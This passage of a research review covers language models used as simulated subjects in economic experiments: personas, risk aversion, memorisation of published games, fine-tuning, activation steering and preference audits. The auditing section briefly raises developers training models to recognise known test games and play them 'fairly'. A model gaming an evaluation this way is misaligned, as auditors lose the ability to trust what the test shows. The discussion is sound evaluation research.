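*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to replicate human experiments with simulated participants. It first appeared in 2022, and *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) credits it as the first work to use language models as subjects in economic experiments.

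They simulated the responder in the ultimatum game. In a typical prompt, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text breaks off after "Ms. Huang decides to". They then compared the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject". Each persona consisted only of a title and a surname. They combined 500 American surnames from five racial groups with "Mr." and "Ms.", formed 10,000 pairs of players and tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. They refined the wording until the models reliably produced "accept" or "reject", and only then looked at the decisions, to avoid adjusting the prompt to get the result they wanted.

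The largest of the five models, a predecessor of ChatGPT, rarely accepted $0 or $1 and almost always accepted $5 or more, as people do. The smaller models accepted offers at about the same rate whatever the amount. Such a model could match the average human acceptance rate over all eleven offers without reproducing the effect of offer size, which the game is meant to measure.

Pairs of names that made the large model more likely to accept $1 also made it more likely to accept $4, with correlations above 0.9. Gender explained some of the variation between pairs. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have reported gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so the 40-point gap may come from stereotypes in the training text.

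Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times, mostly without a persona. The researchers used an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' Turing test, which checks whether a chatbot's choice or a random person's is more common among people. GPT-4's choice was more common 45% of the time and less common 31% of the time, and the rest were ties. Two randomly chosen people would each make the more common choice equally often, so by this measure GPT-4 seemed more human than a random person.

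Like GPT-4o in the later test, GPT-4 did well partly by giving typical answers, offering exactly half in every dictator and ultimatum game. But it was easy to distinguish from people on other measures. It cooperated in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people. In a risk game, players open any number of 100 boxes and earn money for each, but lose everything if they open the one with a bomb. Opening n boxes is worth n × (100 − n)/100 on average, which is highest at 50. Both chatbots usually opened 50, while people's choices varied widely.

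A narrow spread of answers is unsurprising when one chatbot is asked 30 times without a persona. Silicon samples are meant to add variety by describing a different person to the model each time.

### Risk aversion in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions make a model as risk-averse as the people described. The researchers used surveys in which 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models answer the same questions. They then estimated r, the degree of constant relative risk aversion.

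| City | People | GPT-4o, English | o1-mini, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 | | |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 | | |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in every city. One Sydney lottery gave an even chance of 20 or 0.50, for an expected value of 10.25. With the human risk-aversion coefficient of r = 0.42, this lottery is worth the same as a certain 7.3, but with GPT-4o's 1.39 it is worth 1.7. The reasoning model, o1-mini, was closer to people than GPT-4o was in three cities and about as far off in Dhaka. Song and colleagues' abstract describes both models as more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong.

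Chinese prompts made every estimate worse, even though most people in Hong Kong and Nanjing speak Chinese. The change was large in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-4o in Nanjing. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's ten original choices, so the estimates convert directly into a number of safe choices. The average person there would make four, the risk-neutral number, while GPT-4o would make five when prompted in English and seven when prompted in Chinese.

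The models also did not reproduce the differences between cities. The distribution of simulated risk attitudes had much the same shape in every city, while the human distribution varied and in some cities nearly had two peaks. The method may explain part of this. Song and colleagues ran each question three times and kept the majority answer, which removes some variation. Their prompts also told every persona to weigh expected income against potential risks, which could make different personas answer alike. In Dhaka, all the participants were taxi drivers, but the persona descriptions didn't include their occupation.

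### Simulated cultures

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, based their personas on whole societies instead of individuals. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most research subjects.) For each of six small-scale societies, their software searched the web for the group's characteristics, and a language model condensed the results into a profile. GPT-3.5 then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a representative member of that society, answering each question 100 times.

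The differences between the simulated groups broadly fit anthropologists' findings. Agents representing the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, Amazonian farmers who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than agents representing the Aché, hunter-gatherers who share their catch equally. But the simulated responders consistently rejected more offers than the real people had. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect closer ties between these groups and markets since the original fieldwork. The model may equally have applied a fairness norm from elsewhere, and only new fieldwork could show which explanation is right.

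A profile also comes close to stating the behavior being tested. If it mentions that the Aché share equally, a generous Aché agent shows that the model can follow a description, but not that it knows anything more about the Aché. The profiles came mostly from outsiders' accounts on sites such as Wikipedia and National Geographic. Because every run used the same representative member, the method can't show how people within a society differ.

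The agents for the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil are more informative, because no one had published results from Yanomami people playing these games. These agents were comparatively selfish when proposing but often rejected low offers. A field experiment could test this prediction.

### Interviews and records of past choices

Personas may fail because a few demographic facts give too little information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. They also filled in surveys, took part in five published experiments and played five economic games for money, then answered again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each person from demographic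 facts alone or from fuller material.

| Test | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: typical gap on survey questions, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread: standard deviation on survey questions, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Treatment effect: median size relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Individual: survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
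| Individual: average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

In the last two rows, the figures for people show how well their first answers matched their answers two weeks later. The fuller material helped on every test except the economic games, where two hours of conversation and a long survey added nothing over guessing the group's average choice for everyone, which gives an error of 0.28.

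Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model on other participants' interviews, surveys and choices. The training reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer, like the model that always gives $2.50.

One reason for the failure is that the simulated players were too rational, coming closer than people did to maximizing their earnings. Aher and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when they asked simulated participants to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminum. With newer models, most of the participants gave exactly the right figure even though they were meant to represent ordinary people, so prompting a capable model to act as someone else evidently doesn't stop it from using facts it learned in training.

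The simulated treatment effects were too large by a factor of 8.2, but their relative sizes were about right, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. Part of the exaggeration may arise because the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the answers. If the simulated answers in the experiments had 0.70 of the human spread, as they did on the survey, this would inflate the effects about 1.4 times and leave most of the exaggeration unexplained.

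Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur from people's choices instead of their accounts of themselves. They trained the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to predict more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments, holding out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned the held-out participants' actual choices an average probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialized models.

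Centaur also predicted people's behavior better than Llama when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. In one learning task, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among people, not just the average strategy.

For most of these predictions, Centaur was given a record of what the participant had done earlier in the same experiment. That record is a kind of persona based on behavior, and it may predict the next choice better than a life story would, although no one has compared the two on the same games. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires carefully examining its training data. Predicting the choices of new participants is a much easier test when the model has been trained on the same experiment.

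### Memory of published experiments

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose a simple but less famous experiment, the 11-20 money request game, for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If one player requests 20, the other does best by requesting 19 and collecting 39. But if the first player foresees this and requests 19, 18 is better, and so on. People in the original study typically went three steps, to 17.

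Gao and colleagues ran eight early-2024 models 1,000 times each. Most of the models requested 19 or 20, and none reproduced the human distribution. Adding the demographic details of 143 real participants did not make the answers more varied or more human. Centaur gave varied answers, but not in the human proportions. Only a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on the human answers from the original paper succeeded, which shows only that it could learn those answers.

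The researchers then asked the models to recite the instructions for the 11-20 game and for the beauty contest, a famous game that tests the same kind of step-by-step reasoning. The models recited the beauty contest instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never did so for the 11-20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the models' well-known successes come from memorization.

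The suspicion is reasonable, but the games differ in more than how well known they are, and several of the models misunderstood the rules. Two versions of Claude 3 sometimes assumed that requesting one shekel more would win the bonus. A current model would probably not make that mistake, but understanding the rules would not by itself make it stop at 17.

To reduce the chance that models were reproducing memorized results, Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of three of their four studies, all but the ultimatum game. The magic carpets served the same purpose in the tests of Centaur. Another safeguard is to test whether a model can predict individuals' choices. A model may have memorized that dictators give away about 28% on average, but it can't have memorized which of Park and colleagues' participants gave nothing. Accurate predictions of individuals would therefore be hard to explain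 by memorization, but the simulations have not yet achieved them in economic games.

### Too little variety

Adding personas can improve the spread and make other things worse. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compares human and simulated players in a basic game and in a version where players could gossip and exclude one another:

| | Basic game: average | Basic game: standard deviation | With gossip and exclusion: average | Treatment effect |
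|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 16.3 | 42.9 | +25.4 |
| Model without personas | 24.5 | 9.3 | 32.4 | +7.9 |
| Model with personas | 29.6 | 17.6 | 33.3 | +3.6 |

Adding personas brought the standard deviation in the basic game close to the human value, but it also moved the average further from the human average and halved a treatment effect that was already much too small. A researcher who compared only the standard deviations would have wrongly concluded that personas solved the problem.

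Variety among simulated participants matters most when they interact. At the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics* (2026) session, Thomas Henning and colleagues presented markets in which models traded an asset of known value. Human traders in this experiment are known for creating bubbles and crashes. The models varied less in their strategies, kept the price near the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles. A policymaker who tested a market rule on these models might conclude that it prevents crashes, although the models would have caused few crashes even without it.

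The main ways to restore the missing spread in responses are to give each persona more detail or to train the model on human choices. Personas based on Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys recovered more than half of the missing spread on survey questions, and Centaur, which took the training approach, reproduced a mixture of human strategies in some tasks. Raising the temperature is simpler, but it adds randomness without making any persona more like the person it represents.

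### When the treatment changes the setting

A realistic silicon sample can still be wrong about treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Three small models predicted individual answers with an error only 7% larger than that of standard regressions fitted to human data, but their errors about the messages' effects were about twice as large.

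The prompt that best matched individual answers, which included examples from similar real respondents, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale.

The simulated people were also too consistent. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 or higher in one model's answers. If models generally infer people's actions from their beliefs, that could help explain why Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices with money at stake.

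Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified another cause of wrong treatment effects. In a human experiment, random assignment ensures that only the treatment differs systematically between groups. When a model simulates a shopper, however, it has to fill in details that the prompt omits, and it may fill them in differently for each treatment.

Suppose a drink usually costs $2, and shoppers buy it 80% of the time at or below its usual price and 20% of the time above it. Raising the price to $4 reduces purchases by 60 percentage points. A model that isn't given the usual price has to infer it. If the model is shown a price of $4 and assigns a 75% probability to that being the usual price, its simulated shoppers buy 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time. The price increase then seems to reduce purchases by only 15 points, even though the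 model would predict purchases perfectly if it were given the usual price.

Gui and Toubia found this pattern with GPT-4o mini and 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. Raising the current price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what competing products cost. As the price rose, about 1,000 human participants bought less, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

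Specifying more of the background is only a partial remedy. Demographic personas improved the simulated demand curve but did not correct it, and mentioning a competitor's price draws attention to something that real shoppers may ignore. Gui and Toubia instead describe the experiment's design to the model, which makes clear that only the price has changed. This improved the results for every model they tested, including reasoning models, but it may also lead a model to act out the expected result.

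The same problem could affect economic games. Raising the pot in an ultimatum game from $10 to $10,000 may also change who the simulated players are and why they are playing. The simulated effect of higher stakes would then combine the effect of more money with the effect of a different implied setting.

### What a persona does to a preference

A persona that implies a rule for choosing can replace a model's preference. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 played the responder in a game to divide $100, and its two most common answers were to accept as little as $1 and to demand $50. It mostly accepted $1 when prompted to play as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when prompted to play as a legislator. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT-4 rejected significantly more ultimatum offers when prompted to be fair than when prompted to be selfish. The model was evidently capable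 of both behaviors, and the role determined which one it showed.

Personality prompts, which describe a temperament instead of an occupation or a rule, should have a less certain effect on risk-taking. "Cautious" suggests a direction but not how much money to give up for safety. Even the more specific investor roles that Bini and colleagues tried changed few answers to preference questions. A model that imitates a personality well may also fail to match the choices of people who have it. When Park and colleagues added interviews and surveys to their simulations, the simulations reproduced people's scores on a personality test well, with a correlation of 0.86, but did not get better at predicting their choices in games. Those games did not include a pure gamble, so a direct test would give cautious and adventurous personas the same price list and compare their certainty equivalents with those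 of people with such personalities.

Demographic personas usually shift a model's preferences without hiding its own tendencies. Most of Cook and colleagues' models, for example, kept making near-equal offers under fictional American personas. Song and colleagues' results show this most clearly. Both of their models received identical descriptions, and the choice of model mattered more than the differences between the real populations. GPT-4o's estimate of r for the people of Hong Kong was 1.11 higher than o1-mini's, while the largest difference between the real populations of any two cities was 0.64.

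A general instruction to act human is no more reliable. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models such an instruction in the ultimatum game. Seven made higher offers as a result, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already offered more than people did. The instruction seems to have worked as a prompt to be generous, whether or not that brought the offers closer to those of real proposers.

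A persona rarely reveals a model's default preference. One persona's answers mix the default with the model's ideas about the person described, and the difference between two personas mostly reflects those ideas. The default is more likely to show in patterns that hold across many personas, such as GPT-4o's excessive caution in all four cities, though the shared wording of the prompts could also produce such patterns.

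## How training and changes inside the model shift its preferences

Researchers can keep the question fixed and change the model itself, whereas a persona prompt changes only the input. They can vary the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, fine-tune the model on the choices of an imaginary decision-maker with a known utility function, or add a set of numbers to its internal activations while it answers. Unlike comparisons of finished models, these experiments can show what causes a preference, but each intervention usually affects more than the preference it was meant to change.

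### Training for ethical behavior

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave ethically makes it more cautious with money. Models with better safety ratings tended to be more risk-averse, but the correlation was weak and could not establish whether safety training was the cause.

They therefore fine-tuned five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and smaller open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The training set contained only 178 questions, about 60 each on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Every question came with a good and a bad answer. If a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. They also trained separate versions of the Mistral model on just one of the three qualities. Every version then answered the same questions about risk 100 times.

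In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet all $10. In another, the model picks one of six options, from a sure 28 (option 1) to an even chance of 2 or 70 (option 6). The model also divides money between stocks and bonds, and rates its own willingness to take risks.

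| Version of Mistral | Bet, out of $10 | Option chosen, 1 to 6 | Share in stocks, 0 to 10 | Self-rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 6.28 |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 | 6.27 |
| Trained on helpfulness | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 7.02 |
| Trained on honesty | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Trained on all three | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 4.05 |

Training on all three qualities made Mistral more cautious in every task, and it bet nothing when the stakes were 10 or 100 times larger. Training on a single quality had mixed effects. The version trained only on helpfulness bet less than the original but put more into stocks and rated itself more willing to take risks. When asked to label itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, every trained version answered "risk-averse" 100 times out of 100, so the label is evidently a poor guide to the choices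 a version makes.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a different Mistral model and different wording. The self-descriptions of the models trained only for harmlessness or only for helpfulness were mostly risk-neutral, and only training on all three qualities produced strong risk aversion. Training on all three therefore had this effect in both versions of the study, while the effects of training on a single quality depended on the starting model or the wording.

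The other four models changed less. Average scores on the ethics questions rose by 47 percentage points for Mistral, 37 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's score fell by 2 points from about 94%, and its attitude to risk barely changed. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in the ethics score reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. They used more than 2,000 answers per task, but all the answers from one model share the same change in ethics score, so the estimate is based on only five comparisons, of which Mistral's is the most extreme.

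### Caution or damage?

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a prompt could undo the caution by telling each version of Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The original version bet $8.76, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively. The version trained on all three qualities bet nothing in all three cases and always chose option 2 of the six. They conclude that ethical training creates a lasting aversion to risk that instructions cannot easily override.

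However, this version also didn't choose option 1, the sure 28, when told to avoid risk, as a model following that instruction would have. In these two tasks, its answers no longer depended on whether it was told to love or avoid risk, which looks more like a habit of giving one reply than a strong preference. Its self-ratings still changed with the instructions, from 6.22 as a risk-lover to 4.08 as a risk-avoider. The harmlessness version remained easy to steer, betting $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it.

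Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the change in sentiment may have made the model more pessimistic. The lower scores could also be a sign that fine-tuning damaged a small model. Training another copy on 178 answers about cooking would show how much of the caution comes from the ethical content and how much from fine-tuning itself.

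The same doubt affects their most practical result. The Mistral versions read transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, and predicted whether each firm would raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction was 0.124 for the original and 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such caution could lead to severe underinvestment. But a zero can mean either "no change" or "no information is provided", so a model that has learned to report when a text doesn't answer the question would also score near zero. The honesty version averaged only 0.009, yet its predictions were significantly related to what the firms later spent.

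### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models that had already been through different kinds of training. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned from examples of requests and good responses. All six models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered a 13-question survey that financial planners use. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles such as a 5% chance of $100,000. A higher total score means more tolerance for risk.

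| Model | Type | No hint | Told to be aggressive | Told to be cautious | Choices predicted by a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialized in mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
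| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

The last column comes from a separate set of choices between lotteries. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and reported how well the best one predicted new choices.

Instruction tuning made both families slightly more cautious when the prompt gave no hint, but it had a much larger effect on how far a prompt could move them. For Llama, the gap between the aggressive and cautious prompts grew from 10 points to 27. The instruction-tuned models' choices also fitted a utility function better. Post-training may therefore make a model's choices consistent enough to reveal a preference more than it shifts an existing one. Some of the difference may also be because base models are worse at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

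Wang and colleagues call the last two models "RLHF-aligned", meaning trained on human feedback, and report that such models fit utility functions poorly. But one of the two specializes in mathematics and the other was trained on a reasoning model's output, so the result is weak evidence about the usual effect of human feedback.

A base model can also show whether a tendency existed before post-training. Marks and Vollberg found that most assistants rate gains more intensely than equal losses. Llama-3.1-405B, a base model, showed the same asymmetry, rating a £5 gain at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32 on a scale from −50 to 50. Post-training, which rewards agreeable language, may therefore not be the cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the asymmetry may come from ordinary text, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. They treat the base-model result as preliminary,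 since it comes from one model and an earlier version of the prompts.

### Fine-tuning on target choices

Ethical training affects attitudes to risk only as a side effect. An experimenter can set a preference directly by training the model to make the choices that a target utility function favors. Buchanan and Foster used a similar method to give a model a known degree of risk aversion.

Wang and colleagues tried six target functions, from risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, including one from prospect theory. They first tried prompting alone, but showing a model up to 40 of the target's choices did not help it predict the next one. The survey showed that a prompt can push a model toward caution, but the model did not learn from these examples how much caution the target required.

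Training worked better. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target's answer, while direct preference optimization raises it relative to the rejected answer, using the model's original probabilities as the baseline. When the target was a logarithmic utility function, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 83% of new choices after supervised fine-tuning and 92% after direct preference optimization. The highest possible match rate was about 94%, because the target's choices were partly random.

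After a model was trained to be more risk-seeking in lotteries, its survey answers showed much more willingness to take financial risks, but its answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life changed less. A company that trained an agent this way on investments would have to check separately how it behaves when someone's safety is at risk.

#### Training toward self-interest or morality

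*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to two-player games. Without extra training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. When it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Persona prompts describing a self-interested or a moral player changed its average behavior but did not make it respond properly to the payoffs.

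The researchers then trained one version of GPT-4o toward *Homo economicus*, who cares only about its own payoff, and another toward *Homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The utility of a strategy is

U = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if both players use the strategy

where κ is 0 for the self-interested player and 0.5 for the moral one.

In one training example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. The players expect, based on human data, that 33% of first movers will cooperate, 28% of second movers will return cooperation and 11% will cooperate after a defection. A first mover can therefore expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so both types of player cooperate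 when they move first.

*Homo economicus* and *Homo moralis* act differently when they move second and the other player has cooperated. Averaged over both roles, a strategy of defecting at that point has an expected payoff of 51.2, compared with 49.7 for returning the cooperation, so *Homo economicus* defects. But if both players used the defecting strategy, they would average 62, compared with 81 if both returned cooperation. With κ = 0.5, returning cooperation is worth 65.3 and defecting is worth 56.6, so *Homo moralis* cooperates.

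The researchers trained each version on 400 examples that included both the reasoning and the answer. They then had both versions play the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, and estimated κ along with Fehr and Schmidt's α (dislike of having less than the other player) and β (dislike of having more).

| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
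| Self-interested target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o trained toward self-interest | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o trained toward morality | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral version came fairly close to its target for κ but kept most of its original aversion to being ahead (β). In the self-interested version, β fell by almost two thirds, but κ moved away from its target.

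Even after training, the self-interested version sometimes chose the option worth less to it. As the responder in one ultimatum game, it could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. It always rejected, while 81% of people accepted. In one prisoner's dilemma, it always cooperated when moving first, although by its own stated beliefs cooperating was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that too many of their training examples favored cooperating first. The model seems to have learned the usual answer in those examples better than the calculation behind it. By contrast, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved much like *Homo economicus* without any of this training.

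#### Effects outside the training games

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report that the moral training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, from 0.22 to 0.84. It also raised the model's accuracy on a test of social bias from 0.72 to 0.97. It did not reduce how often the model made up facts. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, the moral version's judgments were closer to people's than those of the original or the self-interested version.

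It is unclear why training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas would make a model resist jailbreaks. The moral preference may have spread to other situations, but every example also taught the model to reason step by step before answering, which could help it notice a harmful request. The self-interested version learned from the same kind of examples, so its scores on these tests would help distinguish the two explanations. If its scores rose just as much, the moral utility function would explain little of the improvement.

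The experimenters also had two copies of a model repeatedly set prices as competing sellers. Lu and colleagues report that under a prompt that encouraged high profits, the original GPT-4o set prices near the monopoly level and the moral version set the lowest prices of the three. Under a prompt that encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less, which would benefit customers but perhaps not the company that owned the agent. Chen and colleagues also find that the moral version resists collusion, but they report that the self-interested version charged the monopoly price under the high-profit prompt, whereas Lu and colleagues report a more moderate increase.

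### Adding a direction to the activations

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's weights, whereas activation steering changes only its activations while it answers. The experimenter first records the model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ in the trait of interest, such as prompts that lead to risk-averse and risk-seeking answers. A simple classifier then finds a direction, a list of numbers that separates the two sets of activations. When the model answers a new question, the experimenter replaces its activations h with h + cv, where v is the direction and c is the strength. The sign of c determines which of the two traits the model shifts toward, and setting c to zero restores the original model.

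Steering can show whether two preferences share a mechanism, because an experimenter can find a direction using one kind of choice and test it on another. In the time experiments, steering made a small model favor long-term answers, and in the allocation games it changed how equally a model divided money. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen looked for links between these two preferences in several models.

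Leng and Nguyen found a single direction for risk that ordered the models' lottery choices from cautious to risk-seeking. Steering toward risk-seeking also lowered the models' discount rate, making them more patient, while steering toward caution made them less patient. They report that this reverses the pattern in people, where more risk-averse individuals tend to be more patient. The same steering only weakly increased how much the models kept for themselves in the dictator game, and the effect varied from model to model. They conclude that the models represent risk and time together but fairness largely separately.

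A simpler explanation for the link between risk-taking and patience could be a direction that makes the model give more weight to the largest amount on offer. The risky option has the largest prize in most lottery questions, and the later payment is the larger one in questions about time, so such a direction would increase both risk-taking and patience without representing either. It might also slightly increase how much the model keeps in the dictator game.

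An experimenter could check whether a direction inside the model represents risk-seeking or a preference for large prizes by using gambles with the same top prize. The first gamble might offer a 20% chance of $100 and otherwise $50, and the second a 60% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected value of $60, but the second is riskier. A direction for risk-seeking should push the model toward the second gamble, while a direction for large prizes would have no larger prize to push it toward.

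#### Feelings and choices

Steering could also test whether something like emotion affects a model's choices. Marks and Vollberg asked their models to rate how outcomes would feel but did not induce emotions in them. A formula based on those ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than formulas based on money.

The ratings depended heavily on context. When two of the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the curves fitted to their ratings put winning £12 at only about 1.4 times as good as winning £2. When the same models rated all the outcomes in one list, the ratio was almost six. Changing the prompt therefore altered the measured feeling without any training or steering. To show that a feeling causes a choice, an experiment would have to change the feeling while keeping the options the same. Tak and colleagues did something close to this with emotional prompts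 in the ultimatum game, but a prompt about sadness may also suggest to the model how a sad person would answer. Steering the model along a direction for sentiment would avoid putting that suggestion in the prompt.

### Auditing a preference that can change

If training can set a preference, a developer can state a target and an outsider can check whether the model meets it. Chen and colleagues propose that accredited evaluators run this check before companies deploy models in markets. The evaluator would estimate the model's preferences from how it plays economic games, then test whether the estimates predict its behavior in related situations. The developer would not have to publish the model's weights or training data.

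A developer might train a model to recognize well-known games and play them fairly. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues propose keeping the exact payoffs and cover stories secret until the test. They also note that such a model is detectable if it plays "fairly" whatever the payoffs, as GPT-4o did when it cooperated almost every time.

Chen and colleagues want a certificate to specify the model version, system prompt, tools and area of use, and to expire when any of these changes. Results from older models support this. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of 50 models, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter assistant bet $5.65 out of $10 in version 0.1 and $2.73 in version 0.2, although the newer version rated itself more willing to take risks (7.33 compared with 6.28). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus bet $4.94, and its later Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56. A bank that had chosen one of these models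 for its caution could not have assumed that the next one would be as cautious.

The certificate would also have to specify how the evaluator estimates the preference. Lu and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's α, which measures aversion to receiving less than the other player, at 0.04. This is well below the human figure of 0.16, and they conclude that the model shows little such aversion. Chen and colleagues, describing the same set of games, report an α of 0.18 and call it close to human.

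## Whether measured preferences predict what agents do

The audit that Chen and colleagues propose relies on measured preferences to predict what a model does elsewhere. To show convincingly that they do predict it, an experimenter would measure a model's preference in a choice test, observe the model in a different task where its choices have consequences, and show that forecasts of its behavior there are more accurate with the measurement than without it.

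The comparison forecast is easy to overlook. Suppose nine out of ten models accept a certain kind of deal. Someone who predicts that every model will accept is right 90% of the time without testing any of them, so a preference test that is right 88% of the time is no help. The consequences matter because an agent at work makes consequential choices and must act on them, whereas a model can state a preference without acting on it. None of the studies described here has all three parts for a model's own attitude to risk, delay or fairness, but some come much closer than others.

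### General principles and particular cases

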